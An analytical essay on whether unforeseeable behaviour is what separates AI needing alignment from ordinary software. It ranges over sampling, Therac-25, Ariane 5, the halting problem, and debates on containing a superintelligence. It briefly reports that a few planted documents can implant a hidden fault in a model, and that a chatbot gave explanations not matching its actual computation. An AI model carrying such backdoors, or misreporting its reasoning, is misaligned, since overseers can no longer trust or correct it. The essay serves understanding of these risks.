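# Foreseeability as the Dividing Line Between Ordinary Software and Systems That Need Alignment

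## What it means to foresee what a program will do

Foreseeability is how well someone can predict what a program will do. Some writers on AI safety use it to explain why AI systems need alignment and ordinary programs do not. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that nobody listed in advance. On this view, a large AI model needs alignment because the people who train it do not know what it will do, whereas the people who write a spreadsheet program know what theirs will do. Critics answer that ordinary software also surprises its programmers, or that a system's aims matter more than whether it surprises anyone. Lawyers ask instead what a careful developer should have predicted. Nobody can judge between these positions until "foreseeable" is defined, and what it can mean depends a good deal on how people make the two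 kinds of program.

### Written rules and learned behavior

The behavior of ordinary software follows from rules that people wrote. Those rules are usually based on a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. The specification for a sorting routine is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. A programmer writes steps that achieve this, and anyone can check the steps against the specification.

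European law draws a similar boundary. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives as examples a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month and a chess program that uses minimax. Minimax looks ahead through both players' possible moves, scores the final positions with a formula, and chooses the move whose worst case is best. The legal boundary does not quite match the distinction between written and learned behavior. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI even though human experts supplied their rules, and it excludes a program that forecasts a share price by averaging past prices, even though its numbers come from data. Foreseeability depends on where the behavior comes from, so a hand-coded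 expert system belongs with the sorting routine.

A learned system gets its behavior mainly from training on data or rewards. Language models are the main example, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out the usual steps. Developers start with a network whose parameters, anywhere from millions to over a trillion numbers, have random values. They collect text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In pretraining they adjust the parameters Θ to raise the sum

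Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

which is to say, to make each token uᵢ in the text more probable given the k tokens before it. Then comes fine-tuning on worked examples of the task, such as questions with good answers. After that, preference tuning: in the commonest method, developers train a second model to approximate human judgments of replies and adjust the language model to score well on it. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can hand out the reward instead, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

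People wrote the training program and chose the data and the rewards, but nobody wrote the rule that turns a complaint about a late parcel into a reply. There is also no one-line statement of what a correct reply would be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that general-purpose models have no specification against which anyone could verify them, because they have no single task.

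### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-support agent that has just read a refund request. For simplicity they treat four possible actions as single tokens. The model computes a raw score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a human, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula called softmax turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities,

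pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.637 selects the lookup, anything from there to 0.839 the escalation, and so on. Two customers who send the same message can therefore set off different actions. A higher temperature flattens the odds: at T = 2 the chance of a denial rises from about 2 percent to about 8.

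A program's output often varies even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes it take the top-scoring token every time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that people commonly rely on zero temperature and a fixed random seed for repeatable results, and that outputs can still differ. Willison (2025) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the main cause is the varying load on the server. Computers round off when they add, so the order of additions can slightly change the sum. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their scores can change which one the program picks, and everything after it may then differ. Outputs can also change because the provider has replaced the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions.

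Sampling is less random than it looks. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, input, seed and numerical conditions, the reply is the same every time. An engineer who controls all of these, unlike the customer, can learn the reply in advance by running a copy.

### What "foreseeable" leaves open

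It makes little sense to call a system foreseeable without saying who is predicting what, with what resources, and how far ahead.

A prediction can be about an output (the exact response), a property (whether the response meets some condition, such as being correct or safe), or an outcome (the state of the world that the response leads to). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that exact outputs are often the wrong target, since people use generative models partly to get things they could not have produced themselves. In one of its examples, a company asks a model for a marketing speech. The company would like the wording to surprise it, but it wants to know beforehand whether the speech will be free of offensive content (a property) and whether it will sell the product over the following months (an outcome).

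Foreseeability depends just as much on the predictor and its resources. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. Car A's failures follow the windingness of the road, so a simple curve in one variable predicts them well. Cars C and D need two variables, windingness and fog. Simple curves of this kind don't seem to predict the failures of cars E and F, although a richer method might find a pattern. A passenger can make good use of car A by keeping to straight roads, but can predict almost nothing about a particular trip in car F from its average. The paper also defines a formal score for unpredictability, which is always relative to a family of predictors with limited resources. The predictor can be a person, a separate model trained on past successes and failures, or the system's own estimate of its confidence.

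What counts as foreseeing also depends on when the prediction is made. A content filter that checks a finished reply and blocks it hasn't predicted the output, which already exists, but it may well have predicted the harm. Much earlier in the process, a company may want to know how accurate a model will be before paying to train it.

A behavior is foreseeable when a specified predictor, with specified information and resources, can predict it. In arguments about alignment, the predictor is usually the developer, but the developer's information and resources are often left unspecified.

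### Missing knowledge, randomness and long computations

A prediction can fail because the observer lacks information about the world or because they have not done the necessary computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire and runs a program the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they need to find out how the coin landed. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, they can remove the uncertainty by doing the computation, without learning anything more about the world.

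Standard probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because it requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Real reasoners can be sure of the sum without being sure of the digit. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, makes the same point about programmers, who can know both the language and the program without knowing what the program outputs.

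True randomness differs from both, because neither looking nor thinking removes it in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the case of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss. Measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for heads, 0 for tails), that forecast still averages

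0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21,

and no amount of computing power brings it to zero. What a forecaster can foresee is the frequency over many tosses.

In practice, missing knowledge, lengthy computation and randomness can be hard to tell apart. Someone who sees the output of a good pseudo-random generator without its seed is only missing knowledge, but as far as cryptographers can tell, calculating the seed would take hopelessly long, so the sequence might as well be random. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) conclude that how random something looks depends on the observer's computing power. They also show that an observer who cannot compute an exact output can sometimes still predict a useful property of it. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer without the computing power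 to simulate every cell can instead learn to recognize the recurring shapes that travel across the grid and predict how they move and collide.

### A sorting routine, a chess engine and a customer-service model

Suppose a developer at an online shop is responsible for three programs: a routine that sorts refund claims by date, a minimax chess engine, and a language model that answers customers and can take the four actions in Hydari and Iqbal's example.

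Foreseeing what a program will do can mean predicting its exact outputs. Given three claims, the developer can write down the sorted list without running anything. Given a million, she would have to do the sorting, but she knows how, and the specification allows only one answer if no two dates are equal. The chess engine's moves are harder to predict. She knows every rule in the engine, but with about thirty legal moves in a typical position, looking ten half-moves ahead means up to 590 trillion sequences. Even if the engine skips most of them, the only obstacle is the amount of computation, which is too much to do in her head. With the language model, she also does not know what the customer will write and does not control the draw. Even if she knew the message and controlled the draw, she could not work through the network's arithmetic by hand.

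The developer can prove that the sorting routine returns an ordered list for every possible input. She can prove that the chess engine always makes a legal move, but not that it always makes a good one. For the language model, she has test results instead of a proof. If the toy probabilities hold, she can expect about 19 denials in a thousand identical requests, and a roughly 85 percent chance of at least one denial in a hundred, but she can't predict which customers will be denied. She can, however, put ordinary software around the model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking actions before the system carries them out. A hand-written check that sends every denial to a human would let her guarantee that no customer receives an automatic denial, whatever the model produces. That guarantee would apply to the system as a whole, without making the model itself any easier to predict.

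The sorting routine loses much of its advantage in predictability when the programmer has to foresee outcomes as well as output. If staff work through claims by date and an urgent one is at the bottom, somebody suffers, and the programmer could not have learned this from the proof of correctness. The chess engine's outcomes may be the easiest to foresee, because the programmer can be nearly certain that a strong engine will beat a beginner without knowing how. IBM's Deep Blue made this pattern famous. The language model's outcomes depend on its reply, the order database, the other tools and the customer's next message. A few different tokens can turn a lookup into an escalation, which changes what the model reads next and can affect the rest of the conversation.

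### Two claims about alignment

People use "alignment" in different ways. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three aims of training: value alignment (broad principles such as honesty and fairness), safety alignment (refusing harmful requests) and preference alignment (matters such as writing style). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that people also disagree about whether a system should follow instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests or values. It argues that aligning a system, at least with desires, interests or values, requires predicting the user's future wellbeing, which is a prediction at the level of outcomes. The definition of alignment as making a system pursue what its developers or users intend covers most of these uses. A system *needs* alignment if it requires deliberate work on what it pursues, beyond the usual specifying, testing and debugging.

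The view that foreseeability divides ordinary software from systems that need alignment consists of two claims. The necessity claim is that a system needs alignment only if its developers cannot foresee its behavior. One system that needed alignment even though its developers could completely foresee its behavior would refute this claim. The sufficiency claim is that a system needs alignment whenever its developers cannot foresee its behavior. One unforeseeable system that did not need alignment would refute it.

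The claim that unforeseeability is sufficient for needing alignment fails if it is about exact outputs. A good pseudo-random generator is unforeseeable by design to anyone without the seed, and it needs no alignment. A serious version of the claim has to be about properties or outcomes. The claim that only unforeseeable systems need alignment also faces a difficult case. The mathematics in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* implies that a system that always produces the worst possible result is perfectly predictable. A defender of the claim can say that such a system is merely defective and that its developers would repair or scrap it. A critic can reply that the developers might know exactly what the system will do and still not know how to make it do what they want.

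## The view that unforeseeable behavior is what makes alignment necessary

The worry that people will build machines whose behavior they cannot foresee is older than the word "alignment". Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May. In that paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the then-common belief that a machine could produce only what people had put into it, and that they could therefore always step in and change what it did.

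Wiener's main evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit its wins. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, Wiener reported, the program could clearly beat the person who wrote it. Its list of factors was still fixed, but nobody had chosen its final weights, and its tactics could be "quite unforeseen".

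Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine's behavior, but he worried about the delay. A machine may work so much faster than its makers that they understand what it did only after the damage is done. Even people with all the information needed to predict its behavior might not have enough time to do so.

Some of his other examples involve a mistaken instruction. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has a huge stock of unsellable bottles. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. Wiener had made a similar complaint in a 1949 article that the *New York Times* commissioned but never printed. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted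 that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked. The 1960 article connects the two worries by arguing that if people cannot follow a machine in time to interrupt it, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known learning checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He still held this view in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to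 man".

Samuel and Wiener largely agreed about the facts, but Samuel was talking about where a machine's behavior comes from, and Wiener about whether anyone can work it out in time. Every weight in the checkers program followed from rules Samuel had written, just as every digit of π follows from its definition, but he could not have named the weights before the program had played its games. A writer in *Creative Computing* (1977) similarly argued that if a computer ever thinks or learns, it will do so because of its program, but the program will make its behavior depend heavily on the task and the surroundings. The writer considered it a mistake to conclude that the programmer can accurately predict that behavior.

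### From the toaster to Deep Blue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the worry into an argument about design in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They use a toaster to illustrate ordinary engineering. Its designer pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists in the designer's mind but isn't represented anywhere in the toaster. If someone puts a cloth in, the cloth may catch fire, because the designer did not have cloth in mind. A nuclear reactor is far more complicated, but engineers make it safe in the same way. They think of what could happen inside it, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and design it so that none of these events leads to catastrophe.

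Deep Blue's programmers could not work like this. To foresee each move, they would have had to store a reply to every position the program might meet, and chess has far too many positions. Storage was not the only obstacle. The stored moves would have been the programmers' own choices, so the program would have played no better than they did, and they were not good enough to beat Garry Kasparov. They had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a better player than themselves. They could still be confident that its moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess count as won. (Being unsure of an agent's next action but confident of the result is known as Vingean uncertainty.)

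Deep Blue counts as ordinary software, since people wrote the rules of its search. It became unpredictable because it searched further ahead than they could, and learning had little to do with it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore distinguish machines whose designers picture the behavior itself from those whose designers specify only what the behavior should achieve, regardless of whether a program was written or learned.

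"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" attributes the difficulty to general systems, which act in thousands of different situations, including some that no human has ever met. It does not suggest that Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, was dangerous. The paper compares general systems to people, whose brains evolved to deal with their ancestors' problems but who still went to the Moon, although none of those ancestors had to cope with a vacuum. People also do millions of different things to get fed, and the only compact way to describe them all is by their purpose.

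Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that good behavior may have "no local specification", meaning no rule about the behavior itself that someone can apply without working out where the behavior will lead. If so, the designers have to specify good behavior by its consequences, roughly as any action whose consequences do not harm humans. Such a specification affects what a system does only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster can't do.

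In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky admit that unforeseeable behavior puts the designer in an awkward position. They compare the designer to an engineer who doesn't know whether his airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who assures everyone that it is very safe. They see no other kind of guarantee for a general intelligence. Inspecting the design might show that the system looks for solutions people would call ethical, but not which solution it will find. The assurance is worth something only if it comes from a procedure that never declares a system safe unless it is.

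They draw three consequences:

- Even if the programmers do everything right, they may be unable to predict the system's specific behavior "apart from its safety".
- Verifying safety becomes harder, because the programmers cannot check the behavior in every situation and have to verify what the system is trying to do.
- Ethical reasoning becomes something that engineers have to build.

The phrase "apart from its safety" makes the argument more modest than the slogan that AI is unforeseeable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that nobody will foresee the outputs, but they still want the designers to foresee whether those outputs will be safe. The second consequence is the one that leads to alignment, because it moves the engineer's attention from what the system does to what it is trying to do. I think most engineers would call the missing local specification the weakest step. Bostrom and Yudkowsky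 say only that there "may be" none, and they support this by comparing it to finding food, which is suggestive but proves nothing about safety.

### Behavior that nobody wrote

In both of these cases, people at least wrote the procedure that produced the moves. In *AI Is Not Software*, David Manheim (2024) argued that nobody writes such a procedure for a generative model. People who write software decide what they want and write tests for the cases they have thought of. An algorithm "grows" a generative model from data, and nobody requests its features one by one, so its developers find out afterward what it can do. To change something, they usually train the finished model a little more or reword its instructions, rather than going back to the training data and training algorithm, which are the closest thing it has to source code.

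Boyd Kane's *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI* (2025) made a similar case to readers who know about software bugs but not about AI. Faults in ordinary software come from mistakes in the code, but Kane holds that a model's faults usually come from the combined effect of a large part of its training data. One popular dataset, FineWeb, has about 11 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Samuel's principle that nothing comes out which has not been put in may still hold for a model trained on such a dataset, but it offers little reassurance because nobody knows everything the dataset contains.

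A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed to contrary evidence from the AI company Anthropic, which had found that a small number of planted documents can be enough to give a model a hidden fault. Kane replied that this work had surprised him. The finding weakens the claim about large parts of the data, but it does not make an ordinary fault much easier to trace. The researchers knew which documents were responsible only because they had planted them.

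Asking the model is not a reliable way to trace a fault either. In one of Kane's examples, a chatbot guessed where a photograph had been taken and gave as one reason that traffic there keeps to the left, though a reader could see no sign of this in the photograph. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

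### Fixing a bug and retraining a model

Suppose the online shop's sorting routine puts a refund claim from 10 May ahead of one from 9 May. The developer runs it on those two claims and finds a line that compares the dates as text, which puts "10" before "9" because 1 comes before 9. She changes the line to compare them as dates and keeps the two claims as a test in case anyone reintroduces the mistake. Since the routine has a specification, she could also prove that it will now put every pair of dates in the right order.

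Now suppose a customer mentions a death in the family, and the shop's language model promises a refund the customer is not entitled to. No line of code specifies this behavior. If the developer has the seed and can recreate the conditions, she can reproduce the reply, but that does not show her which of the model's billions of parameters to change. So she writes correct replies to a few hundred similar messages and trains the model on them. She then tests it on 500 new messages, and it answers all of them correctly.

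Passing all 500 tests is good news, but it is much weaker than a proof. If the model still failed on 0.6 percent of such messages, it would pass all 500 tests about one time in twenty, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that failure rate, ten thousand customers with similar messages would receive about sixty wrong promises. This estimate assumes that future customers write like the ones in the test, and the fault may come back when someone mentions a divorce or writes in Portuguese. The extra training also changed numbers that the model uses for other replies, so the developer has to retest things that worked before. As Kane puts it, developers can show that a model is safe on a particular set of tests or against a known threat, but not for every prompt that anyone might write.

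The contrast is less sharp for large programs, where a patch can also break something else and unnoticed faults have caused accidents. But a programmer who finds and fixes the faulty line at least knows what she has changed.

### Objections from programmers and engineers

Manheim's title drew the most immediate objection. One commenter insisted that running a model is executing code, and that anyone who fixes the temperature and the seed can write tests for it. Another, who posts as gjm, suggested that AI is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. The description is true, but chemistry seldom helps much in explaining why a person does something. In a follow-up a few weeks later, written with help from the researcher Abram Demski, Manheim conceded that he had misstated his case and adopted gjm's comparison. His revised claim is easier to defend, since it is that knowing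 the code that runs a model does not help much in predicting what the model will do, whatever people call it.

A commenter on Manheim's post raised a more practical objection from systems engineering. Engineers already assume that every part of a machine will sometimes fail, so they add spares. If each of two steering motors fails on one drive in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one drive in 100 million. The commenter proposed treating a model as one more unreliable part. Ordinary software would check the model's confidence and whether the situation resembles its training data, and would brake the car if the risk looked too high. Manheim answered that engineers can use the same methods on a factory or a construction project, so the methods do not show that AI resembles software. He thought engineers should use them, but with a new understanding of how models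 fail.

That understanding matters because the calculation about the motors depends on the failures being independent. Two copies of the same model will tend to fail on the same unusual input, so the second copy adds very little protection. Using different models with different sensors helps, but they may still share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

Other readers thought the problem might be temporary. One told Manheim that early electronics were unreliable too, and that engineers learned to build them from better materials and in separate layers they could test one at a time. Manheim agreed that this might happen with AI but doubted it would. Another participant in the discussion argued that a system that learns enough about the real world will become an opaque mess however neatly its designers arrange its parts, because the world is so complicated. This is a prediction about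 future research, and nobody can settle it by looking at today's models.

On Hacker News, a reader estimated that language models had become ten times as reliable in two years. Kane agreed that they would keep improving, but replied that a program has a countable number of lines, so it makes some sense to speak of all its bugs, whereas a neural network is continuous and has no such list. This is not quite right, because a network on a computer is also a finite set of numbers, and counting a program's lines does not reveal how many bugs it has. Kane's argument should rest instead on the difference between the two repairs at the online shop. Programmers can often match a fault to a part of the program, which developers usually cannot do with a model.

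Another reader blamed randomness for many errors, since a model with good training data can still give a wrong answer by chance. Randomness does cause some errors, but fixing the seed would only make the model repeat them. Someone else complained that the same criticisms apply to hiring people, whose thoughts and values an employer cannot inspect either. One reply was that managers know this about people but do not expect it of a computer program. Another was that an employer can teach a person who makes a mistake. Developers can also train a model on its mistakes, but they cannot be sure what it will learn from them.

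### Unpredictable behavior and missing rules

The view combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can predict a system's local behavior, meaning what it will do in a particular situation. The second is that nobody can write a local rule that separates good behavior from bad.

Whether we can predict a program's output doesn't depend on whether we have an exact rule for judging it. A programmer could not have predicted the prime factors her program finds for a hundred-digit number, but she can check them quickly by testing that they are prime and multiplying them together. A program that sends the same letter of apology to every customer who complains is completely predictable, but nobody could write an exact rule for when that letter is the right reply.

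A developer who can foresee each action or has a general rule for judging actions can often manage without the other. If she can foresee each action, she can decide whether to allow it without a rule. A rule can be applied to each action as it comes, even if she foresaw none of them, as in the shop's check on refund denials. When she has neither, she has to rely on what the system is trying to do, and this is where Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest. Chess was such an easy case because, although nobody could write a local rule for good moves, the rules of the game define exactly what counts as winning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm to humans.

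Several of the engineers' objections are about the second claim. A Hacker News reader pointed out that most of Kane's warnings hardly apply to programs that write code under supervision. The supervisor does not need to predict the code, because she can read and test it before using it. The software that applies a car's brakes when its sensors disagree also follows a local rule. These protections work to the extent that someone can recognize trouble from the action itself. It is much harder to write a check that stops a model from giving advice a customer will regret in a year.

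Foreseeing each action can replace a rule only if someone also has time to judge the actions. A developer with a copy of the model, the customers' messages and the random seeds could work out a million replies before anyone received them. She would still have to find people to read them all before the customers lost patience. Wiener described this problem of time in 1960.

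## The view that ordinary software is unforeseeable too

The contrast between written and learned systems depends on programmers knowing what their programs will do, but experienced programmers tend to be less sure of this than outsiders are. If ordinary software also surprises the people who write it, surprise cannot distinguish the systems that need alignment from those that don't.

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could not originate anything. Samuel's reply to Wiener was a later version of this. Lovelace did not claim that people would know the engine's results beforehand, since there would then have been no point in building it. She even suggested that someone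 could make up formulas and have the engine produce numbers nobody would otherwise have thought to calculate, though she doubted this would be much use.

Alan Turing (1950) responded to Ada Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the experiment. He thought that people who believe machines cannot surprise anyone make a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

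A critic could reply that Turing should have been more careful. But he also described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. An outsider would struggle only because they don't have the program, which they could otherwise run. Neither example shows that a careful programmer who has the code will be surprised by it. Accidents are better evidence for that claim.

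### The Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. It could treat shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. One programmer wrote its software over several years, reusing routines from earlier models. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off if something was wrong, but in the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software for this. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

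On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and accepted the other entries, which were right. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam came on again. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

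AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message, and one of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only when someone edited the entries quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineers still could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

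The fault occurred while the machine was setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds in several short stages. The program was meant to check for changes to the prescription during every stage, but a coding mistake made it check only during the first. If the operator corrected the mode after that stage, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings, and nothing checked that the two matched.

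AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. The analysis apparently considered only hardware failures, on the grounds that testing had reduced programming errors and that programs do not wear out. The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made unusual typing errors, some of which triggered the bug, and the hardware circuits then kept the beam off.

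Leveson and Turner concluded that in complex software "there will always be another bug". They also pointed out that coding mistakes cause relatively few computer-related accidents, and that most come from incomplete requirements.

For example, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement, which ran software from the older Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and kept running after lift-off, so that an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown could restart quickly. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the engineers were reluctant to change software that worked. The program tried to convert a number that depended on horizontal speed into a format with a maximum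 of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too big. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason.

The engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables that might cause it, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and had reasoned that those values could not get too large. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked this reasoning against the new rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

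These accidents show that the developers did not foresee what their programs would do, but they might still have been able to. AECL had the code and could have found the fault by testing it with a fast typist. The rocket's engineers could have found theirs by running a test with data they already had. Anyone who wants to keep the dividing line can therefore blame both disasters on carelessness. I don't think this refutes the view that ordinary software is unforeseeable too, because some easy test would nearly always have prevented the last accident, and it is hard to know beforehand which of countless possible tests to run.

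### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No general method can work out what every program will do, so people have to guess which tests to run. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists even for determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is known as the halting problem.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether the program will stop.
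2. Use the checker to write a new program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own text. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

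The proof is about idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so if it receives no further input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, one could run it until one of these happened. But even 1,000 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, so this could take too long to be practical.

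In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else people might want to know about a program's behavior. His theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. For example, there is no general way to tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which anyone can count.

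### Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used these results to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R will harm humans when given data D about the state of the world. A second function, Control, would block the program if the answer was yes.

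To show that nobody can write Harm, they described a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out an action that harms humans. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action, so it harms humans exactly when T stops. A perfect version of Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect version of Harm exists.

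This result is about checking every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its available actions would harm humans. They concluded that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. At best, a checker would have a small but positive error rate.

The proof does not depend on learning or intelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that the same reasoning applies to calculators. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if some other program stops, so no checker can recognize every program that works as a calculator, yet companies still make reliable calculators.

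Engineers can foresee what ordinary software will do because they do not need to check every possible program. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made this argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system follows its specification. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about. Sevilla and Burden thought that developers could also build very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. They compared such an AI to a person with pencil and paper, who could in principle carry out any program but does not carry out random ones.

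Alfonseca and colleagues knew that people can verify restricted classes of programs, and mentioned train scheduling as an example. They doubted that this would help with a machine that is supposed to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, because its input would be the state of the world. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agreed. They thought that high intelligence plausibly includes the ability to simulate any program, and they noted that language models can do this if they have external memory. Since they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe, they regarded the lack of a method for building highly intelligent systems without this ability as a serious gap. (They also had a separate argument, about whether an intelligent system can predict its own decisions.)

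The halting problem is rather easy to avoid. A program always stops if each of its loops has a maximum number of repetitions. A typical language model meets this condition, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token and its operator can limit the number of tokens. Whether it will stop is therefore easier to predict than it is for much handwritten software. If the model can also write and run code, the operator can stop that code after ten seconds. Guaranteeing that the model and its code stop doesn't make the model's replies any safer, which suggests that the halting problem has little to do with people's worries about language models.

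Another way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker return "don't know". It could then approve only programs it can prove safe and reject all the others. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a procedure with this feature, and the theorem does not rule it out. The checker would first need a definition of harm, though, and it might never approve a useful language model.

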